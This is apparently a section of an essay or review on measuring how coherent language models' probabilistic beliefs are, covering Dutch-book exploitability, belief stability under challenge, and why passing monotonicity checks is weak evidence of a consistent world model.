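Models can lose money in practice. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes Dutch books against them, as well as money pumps, which are series of trades that drain value from someone with circular preferences. It also finds that interventions can reduce such failures. Goldstein could accept this, since he rules out only perfect rationality, which people don't achieve either. His conclusion leaves open how close a model can get.

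### Understanding and belief as matters of degree

Dragonevskiy asks how hard a model is to exploit, rather than whether it is coherent. By his definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no bookmaker who bets on at most k related claims can guarantee a profit above ε. Betting on a claim and its negation requires k = 2, and betting on a conjunction and its two parts requires k = 3.

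The limit on k has a mathematical justification. Nobody knows a method for checking a large set of claims for complete coherence that is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy concludes that any limited system, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level. A model that breaks the monotonicity rule has failed at a low level, because the bookmaker needs only two bets to exploit it.

One objection is that a model's answers may reasonably vary with context, because in its training text the style of a question is evidence about who is writing and what that person believes. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that a user's choice of language or format is not evidence about whether the claim is true. For example, a mountain's height is the same whether the user asks about it in English or Russian. The model's answers may therefore be bad advice even if they predict text correctly.

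His evidence for the definition is mixed. Before testing the models, he had decided to abandon the programme if the typical profit was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. He noticed the large conflicts between formats only afterwards.

Under this definition, a lack of knowledge can also look like a lack of understanding. By Dragonevskiy's measure, Qwen2.5 7B understands "capital of" but not "higher than". More likely, it knows what "higher" means but not which mountain is higher, and guesses too confidently. It would have passed by answering 50% to every question about mountains, because this test used only negations and paraphrases. Dragonevskiy accepts that such answers would be empty, and says his definition covers only how claims relate to each other, not how they connect to the world.

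Dies and colleagues also treat coherence as a matter of degree and use it as a standard for measuring models.

They also measure how well each belief fits with the others. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but not reject "Oslo is in Sweden". To score a belief's stability, they combine it with each other claim that the model doesn't reject, and calculate the share of these combinations in which the model still supports the belief. The average score was 88% for beliefs about the locations of cities and 71% for beliefs about the uses of medicines.

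To see whether stability affects a model's behaviour, they paired beliefs that the model supported equally strongly, then challenged each one three times in conversation. In each of the three subjects, the less stable beliefs shifted more in 10 of the 12 models. The differences were small, and clearly distinguishable from zero in only 12 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. In one of those 12, the more stable beliefs shifted more.

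If this measure is sound, a model's beliefs may be stable on some topics and unstable on others. Dragonevskiy's results on capitals and mountains also suggest this. If a model gave a specific claim about a distant election a higher probability than the general claim it entails, that would then be weak evidence about the model's beliefs about geography. Stability isn't good in itself, however, since a model can hold a false belief against every objection.

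### Why obeying the rule is weak evidence

The opposite inference, from obeying the monotonicity rule to having a consistent picture of the world, is no safer. A model that gives every claim the same probability never breaks the rule. Neither does this one-line program for the chance that a candidate wins by at least t%:

probability in % = 60 − 3t, but never below 0

It gives 57% for a winning margin of at least 1% and 45% for at least 5%, and it never gives a larger margin a higher probability. It would give the same answers about a candidate who had dropped out of the race. A language model could similarly learn from text to give a lower probability when the number after "at least" is bigger.

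How much a correct answer counts depends on how often a model without a consistent picture would also give it:

strength of evidence = P(correct order | consistent picture) / P(correct order | shortcut)

For thresholds, the program above always gets the order right, so the ratio is 1 and the result can't distinguish it from a model with a consistent picture. For a problem like Linda's, a model that judges by plausibility might be right one time in ten, which would make the ratio about 10. But a model that has learned to always pick the shorter option would be right every time, so the ratio for that model would be 1.

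Better evidence comes from tests that a model can't pass with a single shortcut. The probability it gives for a win by at least 1% but less than 5% should equal its probability for a win by at least 1% minus its probability for a win by at least 5%, even when it is asked in a separate conversation. Adding to the prompt that the candidate has withdrawn should lower every probability in the chain to almost zero. A model could learn a separate trick for each test, but that becomes less likely as the tests grow more varied.

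A model that passed every coherence test might still have false beliefs. As Dragonevskiy remarks, if someone believes the earth is flat but their beliefs are coherent, no bookmaker could exploit them with bets on how claims relate to each other.
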